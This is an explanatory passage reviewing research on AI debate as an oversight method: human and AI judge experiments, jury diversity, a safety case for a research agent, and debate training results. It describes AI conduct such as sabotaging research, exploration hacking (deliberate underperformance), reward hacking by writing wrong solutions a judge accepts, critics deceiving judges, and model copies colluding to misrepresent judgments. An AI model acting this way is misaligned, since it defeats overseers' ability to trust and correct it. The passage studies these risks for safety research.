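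Carro and colleagues tested how prior beliefs affect people and AI models. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten topics in science and technology that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with an incorrect one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed will probably also get questions about their regulation wrong.

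Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Each human judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. The study had 507 participants, divided among five versions of the experiment.

| What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One consultant, assigned a side | 51.3% | 48.8% |

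The improvement from debate was statistically significant, and the small decline with the consultant was not. But the debate group's improvement was from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92. With a sample this small, the final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may be no better than guessing between the two statements. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate makes people reconsider false beliefs than that it reliably leads them to the truth.

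Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that a corrected belief may carry over, but this result too was not clearly better than guessing. Confidence helped identify the more accurate judges. Among people who answered the same question that was debated, including those who later discussed it in groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 75.0% for those who were at least 85% confident afterward. Only 28% were that confident, so an overseer who relied on them alone would leave most questions undecided.

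AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, their accuracy changed as follows:

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the facts and had little to gain from a debate, which may explain why the results differ from the hidden-text experiments. The debaters had no hidden evidence to reveal, so the main effect a debate could have on an informed judge was to raise doubts about a correct answer.

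Carro and colleagues also told the AI judges what to believe about each topic. When the assigned belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions asked each judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false answer may just have been following the first instruction, so these results are limited evidence about stubborn beliefs.

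### Errors that judges share

Repeated judgments average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most judges share. Carro and colleagues cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), which argues that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and proposes diverse juries as a possible defense.

A larger jury without diversity can make the problem worse. Suppose each juror independently has a 60% chance of accepting a certain false claim. A majority of seven jurors will then accept it 71% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Adding jurors helps only with claims that most of them get right, and a dishonest debater will look for claims that most of them get wrong.

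Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury, first grouping their human judges' answers and counting votes without letting the judges talk. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%, the best result of any human jury. Voting improved only a little on individual judges, as expected when each is right slightly more often than not. Three independent judges who are each right 61.3% of the time would reach a correct majority 67% of the time.

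Other juries discussed the question after reading the debate:

| Jury | Correct after debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four people | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two AIs | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven AI judges drawn from five models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

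Discussion didn't help people, and it harmed the AI juries that had to agree. Only the mixed AI jury of seven clearly improved. Increasing AI juries from three to seven members didn't reliably improve final accuracy under any rule the researchers compared.

The identical copies tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. In juries of three, a lone judge whose assigned belief was correct gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with a false belief adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. In the mixed juries, these figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, so discussion moved more judges toward the truth than away from it.

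This tentatively supports diversity as a defense. Jurors in the mixed juries also had different personas, such as an assigned age or occupation, so the benefit may not come from using different models. The reversal was statistically clear only in juries of seven. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed juries, even though voting had worked best for people.

The test also left out the attack that most worries Voudouris and colleagues, in which a debater searches for claims that a particular jury will get wrong. A debater could learn to do this after many rounds of training against the same judges. The debaters in the test couldn't, because they argued for fixed statements written by the researchers and didn't know what the judges believed.

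## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The theory's guarantees apply to players already at an equilibrium, but few of the debaters in these experiments had been trained to win debates. Whether training reaches an equilibrium depends on the network's starting weights, the strategies it happens to try and how the judge responds.

### What a developer would have to show

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues lays out the steps between a theorem about debate and a system that is safe to use. It imagines a slightly superhuman research agent in an AI company's offline datacenter. The agent receives a question, works for about 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the developer then resets the datacenter. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The developer must defend four claims:

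1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Debate theory mostly addresses the second claim, and even there it depends on a judge without large systematic errors. People can't judge every training debate, so a model would have to imitate them. It might do so badly, or collude with the agent to misrepresent their judgments. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. They also point out that in prover-estimator debate, Alice could use a term in different senses in different parts of her argument, and a judge who sees only the last part wouldn't notice.

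The first claim requires that networks of a manageable size can play the equilibrium, that training has stopped improving them, and that the point where it stopped is close to the global equilibrium. A proof could establish the first requirement, and flat training curves are evidence for the second, but the third has little support. Buhl and colleagues note that a computer can quickly solve leader-follower games small enough to write out as a table, but acknowledge that debate isn't one of them.

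### Strategies that training never tries

Training can reinforce only what a network does. Suppose one honest objection would defeat Alice's false argument, but Bob raises it in only one debate in 10,000. Over 1,000 debates, he has a 9.5% chance of raising it at least once. If he never does, both players' rewards level off and training seems to have converged.

A model could also cause this deliberately by avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Zero-sum scoring gives debaters an incentive against it, because if both hold back, either one can gain by using the avoided strategy. But the two rewards always add up to the same total, so the total can't be used to detect that the debaters are holding back. When one network plays both sides, it can avoid the strategy on both.

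Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they count this as evidence that she wasn't holding back. The test is weaker if Bob is holding back too, because more training of the same kind may not make him try what he has been avoiding. Another idea is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate how much reward the agent should have found. They call the lack of a reliable method "a major gap". Better exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right things, since otherwise the agents find more ways to exploit the judge.

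In small experiments, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training removed deliberate underperformance more slowly when judges were weaker or debates were longer.

### Learning a game with too many moves

Even willing players might take too long to learn. A 1,000-bit message, about 125 characters, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, too many for any player to try. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how quickly players can learn when each has N possible messages.

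They measure learning by regret. After T games, a player's external regret is the reward that the best single message would have earned against the opponent's actual play, minus the reward the player received:

regret = max_k Σ_t reward(k, y_t) − Σ_t reward(x_t, y_t)

In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret per game approaches zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

To see why, suppose Alice's average reward is u, her average regret is at most a, and Bob's average regret is at most b. Then no message would have earned Alice more than u + a against Bob's average play, and no message from Bob would have held her reward below u − b against her own average play. So if both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than a + b by switching to another.

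The time needed to reach the equilibrium depends on how the players choose their moves. Chen and colleagues model an AI debater as an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Earlier work showed that with this oracle alone, an efficient learner can't avoid regret on the order of √N, which makes learning hopeless for 1,000-bit messages. A player who always chooses the best reply to the opponent's past moves is predictable, so the opponent can prepare for that player's next move.

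Adding random noise to the past rewards before choosing makes the player harder to exploit. Regret then grows only as:

√(T ln N)

For 1,000-bit messages, ln N is about 693, so the average regret falls to 0.01 after roughly 7 million games, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the message length only doubles the number of games needed.

This result is encouraging, but it relies on an oracle that finds the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages in a single step. Such an oracle would immediately find the false step in an obfuscated argument, so the result doesn't account for the difficulty real debaters have in finding it. The result also applies to the average of all past play, but a developer usually keeps only the final network. That network can be far from the average if training cycles, which can happen in the solver-auditor game.

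Market making lacks even this result. One AI's gain isn't the other's loss, so no single number u limits what both can gain, and the argument above fails. In games like this, low external regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither player would gain by always sending one fixed message instead.

Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches a stronger kind of equilibrium, called a correlated equilibrium, at a similar rate. A traffic light creates a correlated equilibrium because each driver does best to obey the signal as long as the others do. But a correlated equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, and Hubinger's proofs require a market in which no argument would change the forecast. By contrast, Li and colleagues' version of debate makes honesty a dominant strategy if the players repeat the debate often enough, so a player's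 best strategy stays the same while the opponent learns.

Chen and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate 100 reading questions to test the effect of noise. Adding noise to both the judge's feedback and the debaters' choice of words produced more correct verdicts, but the gain was barely significant (p = 0.045, one-sided). The models didn't learn from one debate to the next, so the experiment didn't test convergence.

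### Training debaters

In 2023, Anthropic described an early attempt to train debaters that did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find a significant gain, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, to debate copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. The training favored speeches that made the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

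The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but no more accurate as consultants improved. However, showing the judge speeches from two consultants side by side closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so the debaters' replies to each other probably contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues also assigned each debater an answer, so their experiment couldn't show whether training makes an AI choose true answers, as the safety case requires.

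*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a more direct test at Google DeepMind. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems. Bob, played by the same network, criticized her solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favored Alice, she received 0.75 points and Bob 0.25. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

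The researchers compared this with ordinary training on AI feedback, where the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training on the correct answers, which served as an approximate ceiling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap to the ceiling, a gain of only two percentage points. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the peak has been reached. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer.

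Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Alice therefore had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge in the same number of steps.

Debate also needed a limit on the length of critiques, which is a friction in the theory, not a requirement. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors in full. The researchers believe that debate training leads to exploitation of the judge by default unless the rules restrict the players.

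### Signs of convergence

The same experiment offers some evidence about equilibrium. Because rewards can stay stable while both players improve at the same rate, the researchers matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob's progress faded after about 25% of training and Alice's after about 40%. The researchers saw no clear cycles, but they compared only versions within 5% of training of each other, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

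This supports the claim that training reached a local equilibrium, but it is less clear whether that equilibrium was close to the global one. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained him on the correct answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Ordinary debate training may therefore have missed better play, or this judge may have been too hard to persuade.

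In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as before. This shows that the reward can override an instruction, since solving the problem was the easier way to win. The researchers call the test mild because a model might deliberately avoid exploring right answers in order to keep giving wrong ones.

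*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a concurrent mathematics experiment in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to win by deceiving the judge with spurious objections. The experiment is an imperfect comparison because its starting model had already nearly mastered the problems.

Suppose, for example, that the judge initially accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to exploit the judge, those rates fall to 30% and 5%. A correct solution is then six times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so training still favors correct solutions. This helps a developer who keeps only the solver, but one who relies on the judge's verdicts would discard 70% of the correct solutions. Carro and colleagues describe preventing such exploitation as an open challenge.

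### Whether the critic has to learn

In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, critics that didn't train alongside Alice gave no benefit over ordinary AI feedback. The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result using a substitute for training that needs less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every combination. Choosing the highest-scoring of several solutions imitates the pressure that training puts on the solver, and choosing the most damaging of several critiques does the same for the critic.

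The test covered 28 problems in coding, formal proof and visual reasoning. On the coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference on any of the three kinds of problem.

The two results may be compatible. Selection can only find arguments that the model already produces fairly often, while training can develop new ones over many steps. Arcadia Alignment notes that its problems may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter, and that its measurements were too noisy to detect small effects. If a fixed critic were enough, the benefit would come from giving the judge better information, not from an equilibrium between two learners. That benefit might disappear once the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the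 critic misses.

### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol intended for the safety case, has done worse in training so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play it about long reading passages, with stronger models checking the final claims. They updated the estimator after every round of debates, training it to give more accurate probabilities, and updated the prover after every fifth round so that the estimator could adapt to it.

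Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. With the smallest model, at one billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't match what gradient training can learn, and that a lack of scale isn't the only cause.

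The experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. The prover received only 20 updates in 100 rounds, so it's not surprising that it hardly changed. The provers also often split claims into parts that had little to do with the original claim, and the debates were too shallow to test hidden flaws. The result shows that small models may lack the skills to play the game at all, but not where capable players would settle.

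### When a low error rate is enough

Even after successful training, the agent would still make some errors. To support the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to debate every answer and action while the agent is in use, and retraining it regularly. This limits how far its behavior can drift, but it corrects an error only after the agent has made it.

Their analysis relies on a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. Let L be the most that one decision can lose and k the number of decisions between updates. After T decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned agent is on the order of:

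L·k·√T + L·ε′·T

The first term becomes negligible per decision as T grows, but the second still allows an average loss of up to Lε′ per decision. If L is $100 and ε′ is 1%, that is $1. If one decision could destroy something worth $1 billion, the same error rate would allow an average loss of $10 million.

The fourth claim therefore requires that serious harm take many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotaging the research takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Its average error rate would be the same, but it would sabotage the research in 10% of runs. The developer must limit the errors in each run, not just the average.

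Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses every error to do as much harm as possible. Resetting the datacenter is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs, though copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. The developer would also run several debates on the finished paper and use it only if it passed them all. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five debates 0.03% of the time. Repetition wouldn't help if the paper exploited a blind spot that the judge has in every debate.

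The third and fourth claims both fail where a single error could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the method to these cases by generating many candidate actions and training on them before the agent acts, but they don't expect this to solve the problem completely.
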